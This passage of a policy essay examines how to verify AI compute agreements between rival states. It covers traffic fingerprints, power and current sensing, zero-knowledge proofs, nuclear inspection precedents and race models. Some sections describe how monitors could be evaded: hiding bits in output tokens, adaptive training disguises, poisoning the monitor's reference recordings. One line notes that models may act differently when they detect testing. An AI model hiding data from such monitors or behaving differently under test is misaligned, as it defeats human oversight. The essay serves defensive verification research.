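The gateway's designers also expect exact reruns to nearly eliminate its largest remaining leak. If auditors accept approximate matches, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token of its answers. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

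Neither technique would detect secret work whose results stay inside the data centre or are small enough to be sent out slowly. To detect that work, an observer needs taps between the machines inside the data centre, or some measure of how hard the chips are working. Amodo's pilot, which taps a single rack, is an early attempt at tapping between machines.

Training is also harder to recheck than inference. The operator can save snapshots of the weights, and trusted machines can rerun the training between two of them. But Cankaya's results cover only inference. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so a rerun may not match the original exactly, though exactly repeatable versions exist and DeepSeek has used them. Operators might also invent snapshots for training that never happened, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an open problem.

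### Measure the current

A chip draws electricity when it does secret work, even if no data leaves the building. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor could detect this. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model, trained it or sat idle.

A program cut the recordings into five-second windows and learnt to recognise the declared work, which was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. It was given no examples of training. It then flagged any window that didn't resemble the declared work, and raised an alarm when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows. Earlier systems had instead learnt to recognise training from examples. By Kimpson's account, they were 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but one detected only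 43% of the training when it was disguised in a way the system hadn't learnt.

Kimpson's program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That total includes 47 episodes in which an alarm was already on when the training began.

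The program raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, so this is weak evidence of how often the program would raise alarms in a busy data centre. There were no false alarms while the chip was answering questions, but that was for less than half an hour, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate during such work could be as high as about six an hour. Across thousands of chips, even a far lower rate would give inspectors many false alarms to investigate.

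An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary, undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the program's alarm was on 99.8% of the time. An honest operator would therefore have to declare everything it runs, including routine maintenance, and inspectors would need a recording of each kind of work.

The recordings are also the best place for a cheat to interfere. Kimpson found that a small amount of training in them could make the program unable to detect training without setting off any alarms, so a lack of alarms might mean that the monitor is broken. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm still worked.

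These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. The tests also used disguises fixed in advance, whereas a state would keep adjusting its disguise until it no longer triggered the alarm. A companion study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), looks for hidden training in the power use of a whole data centre, but uses simulated data.

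### How much could a power meter miss?

Shortly before the H200 study appeared, the same researcher and two colleagues had published a much gloomier result. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much secret computing an operator could do without its total energy use looking suspicious. The energy that each operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do its declared work cheaply, let the observer assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on secret work. In simplified form,

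hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty about background energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

On an Nvidia A100, declared operations in a common format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and the hidden operations that used the least energy took 0.51. Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The range in energy per declared operation could then hide work equal to (2.19 − 1.10) × 0.42 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90 of the chip's full capacity. Uncertainty about background power adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use a simpler number format that the chip handles twice as fast.

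This worst case assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, which may not be physically possible. When Kimpson and colleagues built a cheating run that used the same energy as an honest one, the hidden work equalled 41% of the chip's capacity, which is still far too much for an agreement that limits training.

The limit falls as the observer learns more. It drops from 1.16 to 0.34 if trusted machines rerun the declared work and measure the resources it uses, and to 0.059 if the hidden work also has to resemble a real language model and the chip's background power is better known. But rerunning the work helps very little unless the observer knows how fast the chip's clock was running, which no inspector can yet measure reliably from outside.

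If the same fraction, 0.059, applied to 100,000 H100s, which nobody has measured, they could hide 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, since each can do about 10¹⁵. At that rate, a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 196 days, so a power meter could rule out only faster runs of that size.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they use different measurements and assume different opponents. The calculation estimates how many operations an operator could hide from an observer who sees only total energy use. The H200 experiment tests whether moment-to-moment changes in current reveal if the chip is doing the declared kind of work. Training draws power in a rhythm that total energy use doesn't show. The calculation also gives the operator every advantage, while the experiment used disguises that never adapted. The experiment's high detection rate therefore shows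 that current carries useful information, but not that a determined state would be unable to hide anything. Nobody has yet tested how much an operator could hide if it had to match both the declared total and the declared rhythm.

### Prove an answer without showing the model

An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an observer that a calculation is correct without revealing its data. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works like a hash and prevents the operator from switching models later. It then runs the model, records every intermediate number, and turns the rules of the calculation into equations between polynomials. These equations hold at every point only if every step was correct.

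The observer doesn't have to check them everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false equation almost certainly fails at a random one:

chance that a false equation passes ≤ d ÷ number of possible points

With d = 3 and 2¹²⁴ possible points, the chance is negligible. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the operator also masks its numbers with random ones, so the values it discloses reveal nothing about the weights.

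According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof takes little computing, and producing it is the bottleneck. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove what Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, did with a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Producing the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and cost about 6.4 cents, and a single processor core could check it in 19 seconds. Across the models that Solberg tested, producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. An operator could keep the cost down by proving a random sample of its answers, which the observer would have to choose after the operator had committed to all of them. Proving one answer in every thousand would add 4% to 5% to the operator's computing bill.

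Sable isn't zero-knowledge, however. Solberg calculates that it would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on a model with about 400 billion parameters. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply.

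Both systems replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. An operator that wanted to prove its answers would have to serve the whole-number version to its users. Examiners would have to test that version separately, because their results for the original might not apply.

Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for large models by adding up measurements of individual operations on an A100, rather than by proving a full training run.

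### Which methods would survive a state that cheats?

| Method | Main cost | What might leak | Largest demonstration | Main weakness against a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation and confidential computing | Possibly new chips | Little, if the chip is sound | Commercial chips, and a pilot evaluation | Flaws that the state finds or plants in the chip |
| Traffic fingerprints | Gateways, storage and guards | Timing and volume of traffic | None: the gateway is a design | Another route out of the building |
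| Exact recomputation | Tens to thousands of processors | Nothing, if the room stays sealed | Inference on small sets of Nvidia chips | Jobs that nobody declared |
| Current sensing | Up to one sensor per chip | Details of the model's design | One H200 | Disguises that adapt to the alarm |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Dozens of times the computing for each answer | Almost nothing | One chip at a time | Jobs that nobody submits for proof |
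| Whistleblowers and interviews | Rewards and legal protection | Whatever staff reveal | Long use in other fields | A small, loyal and closely watched team |

Researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the electrical and magnetic signals of the chips running them, so an operator would want the raw recordings from current sensing to stay in the sealed room too.

For two rivals, traffic fingerprints with exact recomputation look like the best long-term choice. Neither government has to trust the other's chips, the observer learns little beyond whether the check passed, and the cost is small compared with the data centre's. This method would still need electric-current sensors or internal taps to catch work that sends nothing out. Attestation is more useful between allies, or between a company and its own government, because they are more likely to trust the same manufacturer.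 Zero-knowledge proofs offer the strongest mathematical guarantees and would suit a few important claims, such as which model produced a disputed answer.

None of these methods has worked across a whole data centre with a state trying to defeat it. An agreement that began in 2027 would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence and visits while engineers tested the technical methods on real clusters. Even if those methods worked perfectly, they would cover only declared sites, so the observer would still need to account for the country's other chips.

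### The declared model may still be dangerous

Even if every sample matches, the current never looks unusual, and the observer is certain that the data centre ran only model M, M might still help a novice make a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues warn that even reliable proof that a model scored below some level on a test needs a separate analysis of whether that score addresses the danger. Proof of a training run's size needs the same analysis, because a model trained with little computing can still be harmful.

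These methods can connect the safety evidence to the machines. If examiners tested M thoroughly and the data centre runs only M, their results apply to the model that people are using. But anyone who relies on the match will also miss whatever the examiners missed. Examiners could look for such gaps by running new tests on M's weights in the sealed room. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this and then have their memories wiped. These tests could still miss unsafe behaviour if the model acts differently when it detects signs of testing.

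Peaceful intent is even harder to establish, because using M to plan a cyberattack also counts as declared inference. A program in the sealed room could search the sampled questions for signs of such planning, but a request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether the person asking wants to fix them or exploit them.

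## Rehearse inspections and agree what counts as a breach

Sooner or later a sensor in a declared data centre will raise an alarm, or a recomputed answer won't match its recorded hash. If two governments haven't agreed beforehand what this means, they will argue about it while any prohibited training run continues. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem since the 1950s, and some of their rehearsals and mistakes are useful precedents.

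### Safeguards and treaties between rivals

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that AI researchers often borrow from two separate traditions of nuclear verification as if they were one. The first is safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a state isn't diverting material from its civilian nuclear programme to make weapons. The second is arms control, in which rival states check each other under rules they negotiate separately for each treaty.

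Treaty rules can be very intrusive. For two decades, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left a plant in Utah. But violations of some treaties can be detected without visits. The sensors built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, detect explosions from a distance.

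*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents and discusses three in detail. Krawec rates a public database of news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments as highly feasible, because it needs nobody's consent. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard them. Krawec rates voluntary reports from developers, for instance on incidents and outside audits, as moderately feasible. Hardware inventories get a low rating because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

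That low rating makes sense for safeguards, but two rivals could exchange inventories without a central body. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the two governments sent each other data on their missiles and bombers twice a year. The public database is the easiest tool to build but also the easiest for a secretive state to evade. Krawec recommends copying the IAEA's wider practice of comparing what a state reports with what inspectors find and what others publish, and the database would be more useful as part of that.

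### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some ambiguous tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and believed an American negotiator had already indicated that two to four would be enough. The Americans denied this and asked for seven.

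The number of visits mattered, but it mattered less than the quality of the seismographs. Suppose there are 70 doubtful tremors in a year, of which five are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With N tremors, k tests and q visits, the chance of catching at least one test is

1 − C(N − k, q) ÷ C(N, q)

where C(N, q) is the number of ways to choose q sites from N. Three visits give a 20% chance and seven give 42%. If better seismographs ruled out 56 of the earthquakes, leaving 14 doubtful tremors, three visits would give a 77% chance. These figures are invented, and real inspectors would visit the most suspicious sites first. But they suggest that negotiators who can't agree on a quota may gain more by improving the instruments.

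The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley notes that the effect was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited it. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

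### Two explosions, measured by both sides

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify it until 1990. The US government suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit and doubted that seismographs could measure their size accurately enough. It preferred to measure explosions with a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing shows how big the explosion was. The Soviet government preferred seismology, which required fewer foreigners at its test site.

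In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States set off a bomb in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union set one off at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Specialists from both countries measured both explosions, so neither side had to take the other's word for how well an instrument worked. In June 1990 the governments signed a protocol that allowed both methods, with cable measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December.

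The experiment shows how to settle a technical dispute once both governments want to. It doesn't show that good instruments can produce an agreement by themselves, because it came after relations had improved. In an AI version, carried out in both countries, each side could attach its own sensors to the same chips while the host runs jobs that both have agreed on.

### Inspecting a site that has other secrets

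The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to cover factories that make pesticides or medicines and have trade secrets to protect. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can't refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate limits on what they see, known as managed access. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. In a sensitive complex, it can ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random. If the host withholds full access, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means.

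While negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments tried out inspections at their own chemical plants and military sites. Challenge inspections have been rehearsed, but no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. States may fear that a failed accusation would embarrass them or that the accused would retaliate. An AI agreement should therefore include some visits that don't require an accusation.

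Britain and Norway began work on a harder case in 2007. They wanted inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons to confirm that another state was dismantling a warhead, without learning anything about its design. In a 2009 exercise they swapped their real positions, so Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts and the British played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, and the inspectors used seals and tags to track the mock warhead through dismantlement.

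The two countries also built an "information barrier", a closed box that measures radiation, compares it with an agreed standard, and shows only a green or red light. The host worries that such a box might store its secrets, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

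But this kind of barrier can't prove that the object used to set the standard was a real warhead. Kimpson compares this to the problem of getting honest recordings of a chip's declared work.

### What went wrong in the Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but went on to build an enormous secret weapons programme, partly under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention has no inspectors, and complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

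In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The West learnt much more in 1989, when a senior scientist from Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992. A data centre should be harder to hide than a laboratory because it needs more power and specialised equipment. But without inspections or protected witnesses, a government's promise about how it uses an AI model would be no easier to check than the Soviet promise not to develop biological weapons.

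Iraq had the opposite problem. It had largely disarmed but couldn't prove it. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present, and kept poor records. An Iraqi air force document later indicated that the country had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, said inspectors had to assume these bombs were unaccounted for unless Iraq produced evidence to the contrary. Iraqi workers were soon digging up fragments of old bombs to show what had happened to them. After the invasion that March, American investigators found no stockpiles.

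A state that scraps AI chips or shuts down a forbidden project should invite witnesses beforehand, record serial numbers and keep samples. Deleting a model is harder to prove because another copy may exist. An agreement not to train a dangerous model would therefore be much easier to verify than an agreement to destroy one afterwards.

### From definitions to penalties

An AI agreement would need the same preparations, beginning with definitions, which Panda and McKeon call "really annoying (and critical)". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. Negotiators could measure scale in FLOP, but they would still have to decide how to count a training run that a developer pauses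 and resumes, or one split between two companies. "Dangerous research" is much harder to define, since the same experiment might make a model both safer and more capable.

Once they have the definitions, the two sides can test the instruments together. In a blind trial, the host would secretly run forbidden training in some sessions and only permitted work in others, and the inspectors would say which was which. If the inspectors detected 59 out of 59 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 95% of runs hidden in similar ways. The sessions should take place on several days because, in one of Kimpson's checks, a short recording from a single day led the monitor to flag, on average, 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days.

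Daley's proposed evasion tests would follow conditions the parties had agreed in advance. The testers would disclose their funding, and independent teams would repeat their work. If publishing the details would help someone cheat, a panel that all parties trust could release only the conclusions and how uncertain they are.

A quota limits how often inspectors can disturb the host. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. But the number of visits can be a misleading measure of verification, because inspectors may learn more from a day with the chip logs than from ten tours of the building. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that verification tools differ in value. AI negotiators could set separate quotas for random visits and for visits that follow an unexplained alarm, so that a run of false alarms doesn't use up the random visits.

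The host also needs a way to challenge a finding. It should get the evidence, a deadline for explaining it and the right to a repeat test using equipment from both sides. The observer needs the host to preserve its logs from the moment of the alarm. If the experts still disagree, they should publish both opinions and pass the dispute to officials. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes a channel for AI incidents that they could perhaps use for this.

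Finally, the two governments should agree on the consequences of a breach before either is under suspicion. Daley suggests graduated ones, such as extra inspections or losing access to the other side's market. The deadlines in the table are only examples.

| Finding | Deadline | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that repeat checks don't clear | 12 hours | The host preserves its logs and explains |
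| No explanation, or one that the evidence contradicts | 24 hours | Inspectors visit, outside the random quota |
| A breach by mistake, such as an undeclared maintenance job | 30 days | The host corrects its declaration |
| A deliberate run below the size limit | At once | The host stops the run and accepts extra inspections for a year |
| A deliberate run above the limit | At once | The host stops the run, inspectors seal the chips, and the other side may suspend its own obligations |

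Mistakes should carry a light penalty, or operators will hide them. For deliberate breaches, the penalty has to outweigh what the cheat would gain.

The deadlines also have to suit the speed of the technology. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into a challenged site. On the earlier assumptions about chip performance, 100,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 69 hours. With the same deadline for AI inspections, a developer could finish the run and copy the model elsewhere before inspectors got in.

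### What to do with 11,400 alarms an hour

In the experiment that monitored the electric current of a single H200, the program raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

No inspectorate could investigate so many alarms. If 1,000 of the chips also began forbidden training in that hour, only about 8% of the alarms would be genuine.

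This is an illustration, not a forecast. One alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to estimate a rate, because it is statistically compatible with anywhere from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. Even that range assumes that other chips resemble this one, which they may not, and this one was idle for nearly all of that time. In a real data centre, the alarms also wouldn't be independent, since a single software update could set off thousands at once.

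One meter for the whole building could replace the 100,000 sensors, but the false-alarm rate reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* holds only if a real facility behaves like the simulated one. The study suggests using the facility's own records of non-training work to set the alarm threshold.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. Repeat checks can narrow down which alarms to investigate. Suppose a follow-up check takes ten minutes and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. It would cut 11,400 false alarms an hour to 114, and a second check with the same error rate would cut them to about one. If each check recognises 95% of real training, the two together would miss about 10% of it and add 20 minutes.

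These figures apply only if the checks fail for different reasons. An undeclared maintenance program would set off the same current sensor every time, so the second check should use something else, such as network records or a rerun of the declared work.

Inspectors can also add up alarms across chips, because a large training run uses many chips at once. At the rate in the example, 100,000 chips would produce about 189 false alarms a minute. If these alarms were independent, the total would exceed 270 in a minute only about once a century. A forbidden run that started on 1,000 chips at once would raise the total for that minute to nearly 1,200, so inspectors could ignore single alarms and respond only to a surge.

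A cheat could avoid the surge by starting the chips gradually over a day. That would add 1,000 alarms to the roughly 273,000 that inspectors would expect, too few to stand out. To catch this, inspectors could count the chips that stay in alarm for an hour. Kimpson's one alarm during idling was brief, while undeclared calculations kept the monitor in alarm almost continuously. But training in short bursts could defeat this rule too, so inspectors would need to keep changing what they look for.

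The time available to confirm an alarm depends on the size of the training run. A thousand chips would take 289 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a day spent confirming an alarm would make little difference. If all 100,000 chips were training, a day would be more than a third of the run. The agreement could therefore set shorter deadlines for alarms that involve more chips.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

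Critics of the comparison point out that, unlike plutonium, a model can be copied by anyone with access to it. This is a good reason not to treat weights like nuclear material. Chips are a better match, because a state can count them and can't copy them like files.

AI also has far more uses than a missile, but so do chemical plants, and the Chemical Weapons Convention accommodates them by listing dangerous substances and protecting the rest of a plant's business. AI negotiators have no equivalent list of dangerous computations, so they can borrow the Convention's inspection methods more easily than its rules about what to look for.

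I think speed is the most serious difference. The chemical convention lets its members update the list, but they first added new chemicals in 2019, more than 20 years after it came into force. Scientists spent two decades developing ideas for monitoring a nuclear test ban, and Daley says AI can't wait that long. Daley proposes short cycles of testing and revision that could start with unofficial exercises or separate national ones. Harack and colleagues argue that research before a treaty can reduce the treaty's later costs and security concerns. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the verification problems would be about as hard as those nuclear arms control has managed. Baker recommends building an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly when governments are willing.

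Another difficulty is that nuclear arms control is itself in trouble. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal hindered efforts to extend it. Russia had already suspended its participation and opposes intrusive inspections, according to *Inspections Without Inspectors* by the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation proposes relying on satellites and other remote sensing, with both sides cooperating to make their forces visible. Remote sensing can count missile silos, but it can't show what an AI chip is computing, so an AI agreement would depend more on the sort of access Russia now refuses.

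Panda co-wrote an essay on problems with the AI-nuclear analogy, but still thinks verification is one area where it helps. Panda and McKeon say that technology has limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political, both domestic and international. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", because some nuclear agreements rested on a rough balance of power that may not exist in AI.

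### Joint AI trials so far

OpenMined's pilot with AISI and Anthropic, which Lawfare also describes, is one of the two kinds of joint AI exercise that come closest to the 1988 experiment. It tested a way to protect secrets, but between partners who wanted it to work.

The international network of AI institutes has moved from joint tests to shared methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice. China still isn't among the network's ten members. The network's work helps examiners get comparable results from a model, but it doesn't test whether they could find a secret training run.

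Neither exercise put one rival's inspectors in the other's data centre while the host tried to deceive them. Shih and colleagues discuss how China and the United States could do research on verification that both would trust.

Panda and McKeon argue that the nuclear and AI communities need to talk more, and they propose an "expert verification exchange." Such an exchange could bring together retired weapons inspectors, chip engineers and AI researchers from both countries. They could begin in a third country, with a few dozen rented chips and a published model, and take turns hiding a training run and trying to detect it. Neither government would have to open a laboratory. Within months, the participants would have a first joint estimate of how often the instruments miss real training and how often they raise false alarms.

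## Decide whether to go first

Two governments can start together with an exercise on a few rented chips. For most larger steps, such as admitting examiners, opening a register of chips or delaying a model, one government has to act before it knows what the other will do.

A government has three options. It can act alone and hope that others copy it. It can act alone but invite a matching step, then decide what to do next based on the response. Or it can wait for an agreement under which both sides act at the same time. Setting an example is the fastest option, but the leader bears the whole burden if nobody follows. A reciprocal agreement removes that risk, but negotiating one can take years.

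### Osgood's small concessions

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out rules for the middle option in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Osgood thought the Cold War rivals were stuck because each saw the other's every move as hostile. Under the plan, a government would:

1. announce a small concession in advance and explain that it is meant to reduce tension;
2. carry it out on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing;
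3. choose steps that the rival can see for itself;
4. invite a response, but let the rival decide what form it takes;
5. continue with other small steps for a while if the reply is slow;
6. take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates, and keep the ability to retaliate throughout.

A concession this small proves little by the logic of costly signals, because a deceitful state would also lose little by making it. Osgood relied on the whole series of concessions. As they grow larger and more varied, they become harder to dismiss as a trick.

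In an AI version, a government might first publish a log of safety incidents, then let a rival's examiners test a released model, and later delay the release of a new model so that both sides can test it together. The rival might respond with something quite different, such as a count of its chips.

### Three times a superpower went first

| | US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet nuclear test moratorium, 1985 | US nuclear reductions, 1991 |
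|---|---|---|---|
| What the first mover gave up | Its offensive programme and stockpile | All nuclear tests, for about 18 months | Most of its deployed short-range nuclear weapons |
| Could the rival check? | Only in part, without a right to inspect | Mostly, with seismographs | Only in part, without a right to inspect |
| Response | Moscow signed a ban in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme | Washington kept testing | Moscow announced similar cuts eight days later |
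| What else may explain it | Moscow wanted the weapons and doubted the American claim | Washington wanted to test new weapons | The Soviet Union was breaking up |

When President Nixon renounced biological weapons, his government saw little military use for them because it already had nuclear ones, so it gave up less than it seemed to. The decision still helped to produce the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But the United States may have undermined its own example. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that the FBI had fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret American programme, and that these may have encouraged the Soviet one. A government that wants others to believe what it discloses about AI has to make sure its intelligence agencies aren't spreading false reports that contradict it.

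Mikhail Gorbachev extended the test moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, and that testing kept American weapons reliable. The moratorium also broke Osgood's fourth rule, because the only reply Gorbachev wanted was an American halt to testing.

The moratorium had more effect on other audiences. In 1986 Moscow let scientists working with a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, put seismographs near its main test site. That August the US House of Representatives voted to restrict American tests, though the measure didn't become law. The joint measurements of 1988 followed at the same test site, but Gorbachev was changing so much else by then that nobody can say how much the moratorium contributed.

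The 1991 exchange was by far the most successful. President Bush announced the cuts on 27 September without negotiating them first, and invited the Soviet Union to match them. The two countries had needed nine years to negotiate their first treaty reducing strategic weapons. But a failed coup in Moscow had just shown both governments how easily they could lose track of Soviet warheads, so Gorbachev had good reasons to collect them even without the American cuts. The exchange also included no inspections, so when American officials later complained that Russia hadn't completed its promised cuts, they had no agreed way to check.

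Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the rival matched the step most fully when it already wanted to do something similar. This is a reason to start with steps that reduce dangers Washington and Beijing both fear, such as terrorists stealing a model or developers losing control of one.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous

Before opening its laboratories, a government should ask what a rival will do with the information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows it down, so

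score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − safety. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's safe success as much as a disaster.

If every team knows everyone's capability, then

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

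If two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, the trailing team will drop every precaution to try to win, which gives it a score of 1.2. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of only 0.3 without losing, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the trailing team's capability were 0.3 instead, the leader could take full precautions and still win, so the chance of disaster would be zero.

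Now suppose each team knows only its own capability, and μ is 2. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, because it can't tell how close its rival is. The chance of disaster is then 25% in both examples. Disclosure makes the lopsided race safer and the close one much more dangerous. The table averages over all the capabilities two teams might have.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
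|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Compared with private knowledge, disclosure increases the risk in the first two rows and reduces it in the third, where capabilities differ so little that cutting corners matters more. In all three, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, even its own, but a government can hardly avoid knowing what its own laboratories can do. Halving enmity lowers the risk in a fully informed race from 42% to 23%, while hiding the teams' capabilities from each other lowers it only to 33%.

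The team with the highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−m × lead in score)]

Here m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when m is 1, and 95% when m is 10. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's odds only slightly, and states that discover a wide gap between them still compete less.

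The two models therefore disagree mainly about how much a small lead is worth. Publishing capabilities would be dangerous if AI soon automates its own research, because a few weeks' lead might then decide the race. Publishing is more likely to make the race less intense if the lead keeps changing hands. A state may also rush if secrecy leads it to overestimate its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's remark, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

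*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A trailing state that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile, won't do this unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that could keep the trailing state from trying to catch up. The trailing state gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both states keep to the pact because they gain from it. But when being first brings large rewards, the pact works only for certain sizes of the gap between them.

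### Show precautions before capabilities

A government can reveal how strong its AI is or how careful its developers are. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is mainly about strength, while an audit of the defences around model weights is mainly about care.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't see each other's precautions. Suppose the teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 both take full precautions. They score 0.5 and 0.2, so the leader wins without a disaster. But the trailing team could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would give it nearly a 70% chance of a safe success. It would cheat at an enmity of 1, where the leader's success is worth nothing to it, but not at 0.2, where that success is worth 0.8. If the leader could see the cut in time to respond with its own, even a team with an enmity of 1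 would gain nothing by cheating.

Disclosure by one side is riskier than disclosure by both. A leader that proves it is taking every precaution also shows a bitter rival how few precautions the rival would have to skip to overtake it. The two sides should therefore reveal their precautions together and keep doing so throughout development.

The two kinds of information are hardest to separate when a safety case relies on a model being incapable of harm, because the evidence measures what the model can do. A sealed pass-or-fail test would reveal much less than a list of scores.

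### If rivals threaten sabotage

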